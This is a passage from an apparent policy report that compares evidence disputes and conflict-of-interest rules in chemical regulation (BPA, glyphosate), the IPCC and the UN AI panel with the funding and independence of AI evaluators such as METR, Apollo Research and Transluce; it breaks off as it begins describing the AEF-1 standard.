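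They also thought that the GLP studies could not have detected the harm. One used a type of rat that responded to a synthetic oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in contraceptive pills. In two others, the positive control had no effect, which they took to mean that the experiments had failed. They argued that the mice in a newer study needed so much oestrogen to respond that the effects of low doses of BPA would have gone unnoticed. The untreated mice in that study also had prostates over 70% heavier than other laboratories had reported, which suggested that staff had weighed other tissue along with the prostates.

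The toxicologist Rochelle Tyl, who had directed the mouse study, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies* (2009) that her mice had shown some effects at a tenth of the oestrogen dose in question, and that prostates grow with age. She added that the body deactivates more than 95% of swallowed BPA before it reaches the general circulation, so studies that inject the chemical may be a poor guide to exposure through food. She also criticised the exploratory studies as too small. Vom Saal's laboratory had reported enlarged prostates in groups of six or seven male mice, whereas her study had 28 animals of each sex per group.

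With seven animals in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large. With 28 in each group, the minimum is about 0.76. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. If laboratories also publish positive results more readily than negative ones, as happened with antidepressants, a large number of positive papers is weaker evidence than it looks.

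The argument over the failed positive controls was harder to resolve. Myers and colleagues took them as proof that the experiments were too insensitive. Tyl replied that vom Saal had recommended the dose himself, and that nobody had replicated the prostate effect it was supposed to produce. Judging whether the experiments were sensitive enough required knowing whether the effect was real, which the experiments were meant to determine. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress.

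Both sides were defending their own work. *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (vom Saal and Myers, 2010) noted that the chemical industry had funded all of Tyl's research on BPA. Vom Saal's own reputation rested partly on the low-dose effects.

They disagreed less about GLP itself. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, accepted its original purpose of making fraud less likely. Tyl acknowledged that nearly all the new measurements in official guidelines had started in exploratory research, but she wanted laboratories to validate such measurements before regulators relied on them. This is reasonable, but validation can take so long that official tests fall far behind the science. According to Myers and colleagues, Congress ordered new tests for hormone-like chemicals in 1996 with a deadline of 2000, but the tests were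 still not in place 12 years after the order.

Expert panels reached different verdicts for the same reason. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies*, a 2010 commentary critical of the agencies, notes that essentially the same literature was available for four evaluations done within a few years. The FDA and EFSA set aside nearly 1,000 studies that did not meet their criteria, and the panels that included more of those studies were more worried.

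### A shared experiment

American agencies then tried to settle the matter by having both sides study the same animals. *Consortium-Based Science* (Birnbaum, Bucher and colleagues, 2012) describes the plan for the project, CLARITY-BPA, in which university scientists helped set the protocols. An FDA laboratory gave rats a range of BPA doses and ran a "core" study under GLP, with standard measurements such as organ weights. It also sent tissues to 14 university laboratories without revealing which animals had received BPA, according to the 2023 commentary *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*. Those laboratories looked for subtler changes in the brain, heart, prostate and other organs.

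This design removed several of the earlier objections. Because the researchers didn't know which samples were which, they couldn't bias measurements towards a preferred answer. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* explains that they also checked the animals' housing for stray BPA and dosed the young rats directly. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*, a 2021 critique, reports that the positive control, a synthetic oestrogen, had clear effects on the rats, while the core study found no consistent effects of BPA at low doses.

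The university laboratories did report effects, some at the lowest dose, 2.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The core study also found, puzzlingly, that among females given BPA only until weaning, those on the lowest dose developed more mammary cancers than untreated rats, but those on higher doses did not.

Whether that result looks like real harm or chance depends on how one expects harm to vary with dose. Toxicologists usually assume that more of a chemical does more harm, so an effect that vanishes at higher doses looks like chance. With 100 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about five would be significant even if BPA did nothing. Myers, Zoeller and vom Saal had argued in *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* (2009) that the assumption fails for chemicals that behave like hormones. A low dose of a hormone can start a process that a high dose shuts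 down, so such a chemical could cause harm at only the lowest dose.

FDA scientists thought the core results supported BPA's safety, while many of the academics thought the project confirmed their fears. Sharing animals and hiding the labels had dealt with bias in the measurements, but the two sides had not agreed beforehand on what pattern of results would change their minds. Doing so, as drug researchers do when they register a trial, might have narrowed the disagreement.

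### A limit 20,000 times lower

Toxicologists often set a safe daily intake by taking the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and dividing it by 100. For BPA, Tyl's studies put that dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, and in 2007 EFSA set a limit of 50 micrograms per kilogram. It lowered the limit to a temporary 4 micrograms in 2015 and to 0.2 nanograms in April 2023, 20,000 times below the 2015 limit.

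EFSA had changed how it selected evidence. It published its method in advance and considered academic studies alongside those done under GLP. EFSA based the new limit on a study in which mice exposed to BPA had more Th17 cells, which are immune cells that play a part in inflammation.

The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment objected that nobody had shown that this change in mice leads to illness. The German institute calculated its own limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. Agencies in North America, Australia and Asia still think that typical exposures, of less than 0.5 micrograms a day, pose no significant risk, according to *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, a 2025 paper on the core study. An intake of 0.5 micrograms is 2,500 times EFSA's limit.

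The medicines agency also cited CLARITY-BPA as evidence that BPA did not affect these immune cells. The 2023 commentary, which supported EFSA, pointed out that nobody in the project had measured them. But this does not answer the main objection. Whether to treat an early biological change as harm, before anyone knows if it leads to illness, is partly a question of inductive risk. The European Commission chose caution and in December 2024 banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

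### Glyphosate and its two verdicts

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Some of its early safety tests were among IBT's invalid studies, and Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005) states that the company repeated them all. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

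| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can it cause cancer at some level of exposure? | Is it a cancer hazard, and is it safe as people use it? |
| Substance | Glyphosate and products containing it | Mainly glyphosate alone |
| Evidence | Published studies and public government documents | These and companies' unpublished studies |
| Cancer in people | Limited evidence, for non-Hodgkin lymphoma | Very limited evidence |
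| Cancer in animals | Sufficient evidence | Tumours judged unrelated to glyphosate |
| Damage to DNA | Strong evidence | Judged unlikely |

The conflict arose partly because IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess risk at real exposures. But EFSA also rejected the hazard finding, so the two bodies disagreed about the evidence itself.

In a mouse study that Monsanto commissioned in the early 1980s, statistical significance depended on the choice of test and on whether one additional tumour was counted. Groups of about 50 males given zero, low, medium and high doses developed 0, 0, 1 and 3 kidney tumours respectively. If one compares only the high-dose group with the untreated mice, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. A trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across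 all four groups, gives about 2%. A pathologist whom Monsanto consulted later identified a tumour in one of the untreated mice. Counting it raises the trend figure to between 6% and 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

IARC gave more weight to trend tests. EFSA, working from a draft by the German institute, discounted the mouse tumours because they were inconsistent across studies, appeared at very high doses, and fell within the range for untreated mice in earlier experiments. In 2016 Christopher Portier and more than 90 other scientists objected that the proper comparison was with untreated animals in the same experiment. Toxicologists were already arguing about which controls to use when Jasanoff described their disputes in the 1990s.

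The choice of studies also mattered. In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared IARC's evidence on genetic damage with that of the US EPA, which had sided with EFSA. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which were negative, while IARC relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which were positive. Benbrook had worked as an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, and Portier, who had advised IARC's panel, later took paid work for lawyers bringing such cases. These ties are a reason to check their arguments, which anyone can do by repeating Benbrook's count or rerunning a trend test.

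In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review that found Monsanto's herbicide glyphosate safe. In a 2015 internal email, a Monsanto scientist suggested that the company write a new paper and have outside experts "just edit & sign their names so to speak", and said it had handled the 2000 review the same way. The email became public through lawsuits in 2017. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review.

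The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the email became public. Its editor cited doubts about who had written the review, possible undisclosed payments, and its reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies for its conclusions about cancer. By then, the review had become one of the most cited papers on glyphosate, as Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2025.

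EFSA had said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not affect its conclusion, because it examined the original studies and not just reviews of them. This is a good answer to concerns about the review, but companies supplied most of the original studies too. The retraction also does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. A 2018 study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. EFSA's new assessment in 2023 found no critical concerns, and the European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years.

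### Who writes the methods

If the choice of a test or comparison can decide the verdict, companies have a reason to influence the official methods. In a 2018 study, Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, looked at 12 methods for assessing them and reported that industry had developed or promoted 11.

The figure needs careful interpretation because a campaign group chose the methods and did the counting, and "developed or promoted" covers anything from writing a method to supporting one that academics had invented. A method with industry backing can also be sound. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, PAN Europe would have to show that the methods moved decisions away from the public interest. Still, if its count is roughly right, industry was involved in nearly all the methods it examined, and a regulator would have had few alternatives developed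 without industry.

As with drugs, the argument for involving industry is that its toxicologists have experience with the tests. In Tyl's account of how a new test becomes official, one laboratory works out the details, then government, industry and contract laboratories try the test on chemicals with known effects, some under code names. The results go to reviewers, and a draft is published for comment. But companies' laboratories could help measure how well a test performs without having a say in whether regulators adopt it.

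The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has had particular trouble keeping these roles apart. In 2012 the chair of its management board resigned to lead the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, which food and chemical companies fund. The European Parliament then delayed approving EFSA's accounts, partly over conflicts of interest.

In 2017, EFSA's board adopted an independence policy that introduced a cooling-off period for its expert panels. Scientists who have worked for a company, or advised it, on matters that a panel covers must wait two years before joining that panel. Members may still receive up to a quarter of their research budget from industry. Under a rule like this, Paul Wright could not have gone straight from Monsanto to judging one of its chemicals.

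Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought the policy too weak. It mainly objected that EFSA checks a scientist's ties only against the subject of the panel, so paid work for the same company on another subject may not count. In 2017 the group reported that 46% of EFSA's experts had financial conflicts of interest, using a much broader definition than EFSA's. The European Parliament has also asked for a cooling-off period that covers all such ties. EFSA has answered that stricter rules would exclude experts it needs. The experiments on allegiance give the critics some support, since loyalty to whoever is paying may extend to other subjects, but nobody has tested whether two years is long enough for that loyalty to fade.

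A separate reform makes it harder for companies to leave out studies with unwelcome results. Since March 2021, they have had to notify EFSA of the safety studies they commission for an application before the work begins. EFSA also publishes the studies that companies submit, apart from confidential details, so outsiders can check how EFSA interpreted them.

### What AI evaluation could repeat

Regulators treated GLP, a standard for how laboratories work, as proof that the laboratories' tests detected danger, and AI evaluation seems most likely to repeat that mistake. An evaluator could meet every requirement of AEF-1 and still use a test that misses the harm. It would help to run a kind of positive control, in which evaluators try the test on a model that researchers have deliberately given the dangerous ability, and distrust the test if it finds nothing. Another risk is that developers change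 evaluators' wording. Without seeing the draft, readers of METR's passage on Claude Mythos 5.1 cannot tell what Anthropic changed, if anything. Invented results should be easier to catch than they were at IBT, but only if somebody keeps the records and the exact model and has the right to check them. Disputes over methods will probably last longer, as the one over BPA has.

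## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

A single body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assesses the evidence on climate change for 195 member governments, nearly every government in the world. In the disputes over BPA and glyphosate, by contrast, several agencies read much the same studies and reached different verdicts. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988.

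The IPCC assesses research but does none of its own, as its chair, Skea (2025), has stressed. It doesn't test products or set rules. Governments set emission limits through national laws and UN negotiations, and the IPCC is supposed to inform them without recommending a policy. A biased IPCC author therefore has less direct power than a biased AI evaluator whose report could delay a model's release.

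### How the IPCC writes a report

A full assessment takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The procedures in IPCC (2013) have five main steps:

1. Experts draft an outline, and the governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments have elected, chooses among them and can add others. It aims for a range of views and regions, and for a mix of newcomers and experienced authors.
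3. The authors, who are volunteers, assess the published research and write the chapters.
4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Review editors check that the authors take the comments seriously, but the authors have the final say on their chapter.
5. Governments approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, consulting the authors to keep it consistent with the chapters. They accept the full report without going through each line.

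IPCC authors often assess work in their field, including their own papers. This is hard to avoid because the people who know a subject best have usually published on it. The main protection is that many other people check the text. Drafts of the 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments, and the IPCC now publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. If AI evaluators did the same, readers could see what a developer had asked them to change.

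Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but it also lets governments weaken the text. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* reports that oil-producing countries, among others, have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel". In 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary, although the figures stayed in the full report. Governments' influence may also be less visible. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) argues that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias the reports.

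A developer that reviews an evaluator's wording, as Anthropic did with METR's, has a similar opportunity. But governments at an IPCC session have opposing interests and can block one another's changes, whereas a developer usually negotiates one-on-one with the evaluator.

### The emails and the glaciers

In November 2009, weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, hackers released more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Several of the scientists involved had worked on IPCC reports. In one email the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Critics took this as proof that authors were using the IPCC to protect their own side.

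The university commissioned two inquiries. One, led by Ronald Oxburgh, found no deliberate scientific malpractice but said the unit should have worked more closely with statisticians. The other, led by Muir Russell, did not doubt the scientists' honesty but criticised their lack of openness about data. It also found that the IPCC report had discussed both papers in Jones's email. Critics objected that Oxburgh chaired a wind energy company and that one of Russell's team had spent 18 years at the university.

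The physicist Richard Muller, whose sympathies were the opposite, then provided a better test. He had criticised climate scientists' use of temperature data, and he led a new analysis with some money from a foundation of the Koch family, whose fortune comes partly from oil. In 2011 his team found almost the same warming as Jones's unit had. Muller could check the earlier result because thousands of weather stations had left records.

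The IPCC's other embarrassment was a real error in its 2007 report, which gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. The authors had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers questioned the passage, but the authors left the date in. The passage was in a chapter on Asia, so the line-by-line approval of the summary did not cover it. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

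### The 2010 review

The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) judged the process successful overall. Other reviews had already concluded that the errors left the main findings intact. The council's committee of 12 experts recommended several reforms:

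- An executive committee, with three independent members, should act for the IPCC between its yearly meetings.
- Review editors should use their full authority to make authors deal with important comments and reflect genuine controversies.
- The IPCC should publish criteria for choosing its leaders and authors, and authors should document that they had considered the full range of thoughtful views.
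- Authors should give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence behind them.
- The IPCC should respond faster to criticism, and its leaders should avoid advocating particular policies.

The council also called for a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC had lacked for more than 20 years. The IPCC adopted many of the reforms, but it filled the new executive committee entirely with its own leaders.

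Polls suggest that the crisis cut public support for climate science somewhat, at least for a while. The polling company Populus found that the share of British adults who thought climate change was happening and largely man-made fell from 41% in November 2009 to 26% in February 2010. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found in surveys that the share of Americans who thought the world was warming fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010. They concluded that the emails had reduced trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

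The emails cannot explain all of this, because the Pew Research Center's polls recorded the same fall, from 71% to 57%, between April 2008 and October 2009, before the emails became public. The recession may have been one reason, because people worry less about the climate when they fear for their jobs. By September 2012 Leiserowitz's figure had recovered to 70%. Most of these questions were about warming and scientists in general, so the polls cannot show whether the reforms made people trust the IPCC more.

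### Separating conflict from bias

The IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011. The latest version, IPCC (2024), covers current interests that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A person has a conflict if he or she "could secure a direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. The policy deals with conflicts by removing the interest or the person. It treats bias, meaning a strongly held point of view, separately, and deals with it by putting people who disagree on the same team.

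An engineer who is convinced that the world needs carbon capture has a bias, while one who owns a patent on it may have a conflict of interest. In *Patent-holders on expert committees*, Thorstensen looked at several IPCC reports and found that patent-holders were most common on the teams covering infrastructure, industry and transport.

The distinction would suit AI evaluation, where excluding everyone with strong opinions would leave few experts. An evaluator who believes that careful companies make AI safer could work alongside one who doubts it. An evaluator with a pending job application to the developer should step aside. The IPCC's policy counts a pending application as a current interest, but not the possibility of applying in the future. It also excludes past interests that have expired, so it has no fixed cooling-off period like the one at EFSA.

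Authors declare their interests on confidential forms before they start work. Those with a conflict can, for instance, sell the investment that causes it or recuse themselves from the relevant discussions. In exceptional cases the IPCC can keep an author whose contribution is unique, but it must disclose the conflict and explain its decision.

Enforcement depends heavily on trust. A committee of the IPCC's elected leaders and two legal experts rules on difficult cases, including those of other leaders, though members recuse themselves from their own. According to IPCC (2018), in 2013 the committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's two leadership bodies and found no conflicts, although some committee members had worried that the forms contained little information. Curry (2011), a blog post by a climate scientist critical of the IPCC, reproduces the instructions scientists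 received with an early form, which included the line "We rely on your professionalism, common sense and honesty." The forensic experts in Murrie's study were also honest professionals, but they could not predict who would be swayed.

### The Greenpeace scenario

A dispute over renewable energy tested the new policy almost immediately. In May 2011, days before adopting it, the IPCC released the summary of a special report on renewables. The press release opened with the claim that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by mid-century with the right policies. Johnson's *Q&A: Debate Over Climate Panel Bias* points out that the full report came out more than a month later, so readers could not yet check where the figure came from.

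The exact figure was 77%, and it came from a scenario that Greenpeace had produced with a renewable energy trade association. Sven Teske of Greenpeace co-wrote the scenario and was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it. Steve McIntyre, a blogger and longtime critic of the IPCC, drew attention to this in June. Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who accepted the mainstream science, agreed that Teske should not have been reviewing his own work. Both also objected to the headline. The report covered 164 scenarios, and 77% was the highest share of renewables in any of them. Just over half had a share above 27%.

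Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the responsible working group, replied that the IPCC deliberately brought together authors with different views. Teske was one of many authors, and the scenario was one of four the team had chosen to illustrate the range. A journal had also published the scenario.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that one campaigner controlled the chapter, and nobody showed that Teske had chosen the headline. It does less to justify letting him assess his own scenario. His colleagues could have written those passages without him, and he could still have contributed his knowledge to the rest of the chapter. The 2011 policy might not have required this, because Teske stood to gain influence and reputation more than money. An additional rule that no one should be responsible for judging work they helped produce would cover such cases. In AI evaluation, someone other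 than a benchmark's designers would then decide whether the benchmark is valid.

### Words for uncertainty

IPCC authors have to tell governments how sure they are, and they use two scales for this. Confidence describes how well research supports a finding. Authors judge the amount and quality of the evidence and how far it agrees, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood gives the probability of a particular outcome, and each of its main terms has a fixed meaning:

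| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The three working groups used different scales to express uncertainty in the 2007 assessment. The group covering the effects of climate change used "high confidence" to mean about an eight in ten chance of being right. The InterAcademy Council found that the group had given this rating to some statements with little evidence, and to others so vague that they could hardly be wrong. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by expressing high confidence that a model "may assist some attackers". A claim about how much the model improves a novice's chance of completing a particular task would be more useful, even if made with low confidence.

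Readers also misunderstand the IPCC's terms for likelihood. When David Budescu and colleagues asked people to assign probabilities to these terms in sentences from IPCC reports, many put "very likely" well below its official minimum of 90%, even when they had the official scale. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

Even a reader who understands the scale can miss a serious risk. A "likely" range for sea level rise leaves up to a 34% chance that the true figure falls outside it. If half of that chance lies above the range, the sea has up to a 17% chance of rising further than the top figure. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the chance of danger reaches about 5%, and therefore needs to know what lies beyond the range.

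### What consensus can hide

The IPCC's rules require lead authors to describe competing views that have significant scientific support, and its governing principles allow governments that cannot agree on a text to have their differences recorded. But authors who want to give policymakers a clear message may still leave out whatever they cannot agree on.

*Discerning Experts* (2019), by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, studied assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet, which is the main IPCC case. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range assumed that the ice sheets' flow into the sea would not speed up further, because the authors could not agree on how to estimate that effect. The report disclosed the omission and said larger rises were possible, but the numbers were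 easier to quote than the caveat. The next assessment, in 2013, included faster flow and projected 26 to 82 centimetres.

Oppenheimer and colleagues argue that assessments should treat consensus as one possible result and report the range of expert opinion when experts do not agree. Three subjects are too few to show how often the problem occurs, and some of the researchers had taken part in assessments. The pressure to agree does not always make a report too cautious, since the glacier error exaggerated the danger. The IPCC has also become more willing to report outcomes on which experts disagree. In 2021 it stated, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

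### Who writes the scenarios

The IPCC relies on scenarios from computer models of the economy, energy use and the climate to show how the world could limit warming. It stopped commissioning its own scenarios in 2006 and left the work to researchers. A fairly small group of modellers now builds most of the scenarios, and some of these modellers also write the IPCC chapters that assess the scenarios.

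Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argue that this gives modellers influence over which policies look possible. Their main example is a plan to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. In a model, this can remove carbon from the air later in the century, so emissions don't have to fall as fast today. Nobody had done it at anything like the scale in the models. Yet the climate scientist Kevin Anderson found that, of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C, 344 relied on large-scale carbon removal. Governments could then adopt the target believing that experts had found a practical way to meet it.

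Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch compare the scientists to mapmakers, who show politicians the possible routes and leave the choice to them. Modellers also point out that a scenario shows what would follow from certain assumptions and is not a recommendation. These replies are fair as long as the scenarios include the options that other people want to consider. In 2018 the IPCC highlighted a pathway that met a stricter target through much lower energy use, without burning plants and burying the carbon. Critics can therefore add options, but only after someone has spent the time and money to model them.

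AI evaluators have similar influence. In their safety policies, developers may set a threshold for a danger that has a well-known test but write only a sentence about one that nobody knows how to test for.

### Two science panels for AI

Governments have supported two international assessments of AI research that resemble the IPCC's. One, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. The UK government appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, and he selects the writers. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* describes the procedures for the first edition. Nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN advised the chair, but governments did not approve the text line by line. The report could note dissenting views that remained after attempts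 to reach agreement. The UK's stated aims for the process were openness, transparency, diverse expertise and evaluation based on evidence, with no mention of conflicts of interest.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, with no more than two from any country or any employer. Members must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and keep the information up to date. More than 2,600 people applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, then the Secretary-General recommended a list and the General Assembly voted on it.

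Desmarais (2026) reports that the vote in February 2026 was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine, which abstained, was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Because Bengio leads both assessments, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separately led groups would be.

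Like the IPCC, the UN panel sets no rules. According to the UN's *FAQ*, its findings don't need UN approval. This protects the scientists from political editing, but governments that never agreed to the text can dismiss it more easily. The IPCC's member governments decide its procedures together, but Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, notes that the UN panel's founding resolution left procedures to the panel's leaders. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies.

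The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objected that the panel had not published its members' interests or explained how it reached conclusions when they disagreed. The report said only that "no member endorses every point". It named its funders, three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts they gave. It also warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Tucker and colleagues did not accuse the panel of capture. Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed creating the panel.

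They recommended a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, much like the IPCC's but with public declarations. The case for this grew stronger in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This was one news outlet's investigation, and a tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding. But outsiders cannot judge how much such ties matter while members' declarations stay private. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027.

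## What AI evaluators' records show about their ties

Transluce evaluates the kind of models that Anthropic and OpenAI build. In 2025, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees another 6%, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Outsiders know these figures only because Transluce chose to publish them. Other evaluators also name their funders, and many of their staff list past jobs on public websites, so their ties are easier to study than those of the UN panel's members.

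Evaluators can have ties to a developer that aren't financial. An evaluator may have worked for the developer or hope to work there (a career tie), be married to one of its employees or share an office with them (a social tie), or agree with its founders about what makes AI dangerous (an ideological tie). A rule against taking the developer's money doesn't cover an evaluator's friendships there.

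### Who pays

METR and Apollo Research have made opposite choices about fees. METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks its clients for a fair market fee because it wants evaluation to develop as larger industries have. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates.

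Apollo's ban on contingent fees removes the most direct incentive to please a client, but an evaluator may still want to please the client to win the next contract. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the same incentive. Many assessors are small enough to become dependent on regular work from a single AI company, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

Transluce's policy falls between the two. It allows payment from developers, but Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026 and received nothing from developers as organisations in 2025. The 38% from developers' employees came as donations without conditions. Transluce publishes the total but not the number of donors, which matters because one person who gives a third of the budget has far more influence than fifty who give it between them. The total also includes only donations from people who worked for a developer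 when they gave, so it would leave out a gift from someone who had left a month earlier and still owned a large block of shares.

METR accepts nothing of value from developers except free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. It uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and argues that an organisation taking millions of dollars' worth of them is not independent.

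Donated tokens should be treated differently depending on how METR uses them. Tokens spent on testing the donor's own model are a form of access, much as a company lets its accountants use its archive for free. Tokens spent on METR's other research are closer to a grant, because they replace money it would otherwise have to raise. If METR published the value of the tokens it uses for other research each year, readers could judge how much that research depends on the companies.

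The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator, is a useful comparison because its staff are federal employees. US criminal law forbids them to work on a matter that would affect the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with, unless they get a waiver. Ethics regulations also normally bar them for a year from cases involving a former employer.

| | Main income | Shares in developers | Past and future jobs at developers |
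|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small European AI Office contract and free tokens | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Same general rule |
| Apollo Research | Fees from the parties it works for | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation | No rule in its published norms |
| Transluce | Donations, including 38% of 2025 revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic employees | Holds none itself; recuses staff with significant holdings, including through a spouse or dependant | Recuses current employees; no specific rule on past jobs or job offers |
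| CAISI | US government | Federal law bars work that affects one's own finances | Recusal during job talks; normally a year's distance from a former employer |

Governments have other interests, such as promoting their own AI industries, and they recruit from the same small field. The UK AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. The institute is also one of METR's funders, so if the two reached the same conclusion about a model, their evaluations would not be entirely independent.

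### Donors with a stake in the companies

METR's ban on donations from developers' employees does not cover investors. Gyges traces money from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. METR's more recent income includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always expected this money to reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

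METR has a more direct link to Anthropic through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have also led to funding for METR. The fund distributes grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

People in these chains also know each other. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. He also helped METR develop the idea behind developers' safety policies.

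Donors might reply, as Bak-Coleman anticipates, that they have moved their Anthropic shares into charities and can no longer profit from them. That would remove the personal gain, but the charities would still have more to give away if Anthropic's value rose, and some of their grants might go to evaluators.

In January 2026 Anthropic's seven founders announced that they would give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* valued at up to $37.8 billion from reported shareholdings. The founders named no recipients. If evaluators received 1% of that sum, they would get up to $378 million, a very large amount for a field in which METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has about 35 employees. METR's rules would bar it from taking the founders' money while they work at Anthropic. Transluce's rules would allow it to take the money but require it to disclose the share of its revenue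 that came from them.

Developers and evaluators also set different limits on business ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that an evaluator hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum asks in its open letter that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic lists among its evaluators, is far too big to depend on one partner, but in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to corporate customers. Accenture could therefore meet Anthropic's requirements but not the Forum's.

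### AEF-1 and a completed checklist

AEF-1, the Forum's standard, runs to about 19 pages and ends with a checklist for evaluators to complete for each report. Its main clauses on independence cover these points:

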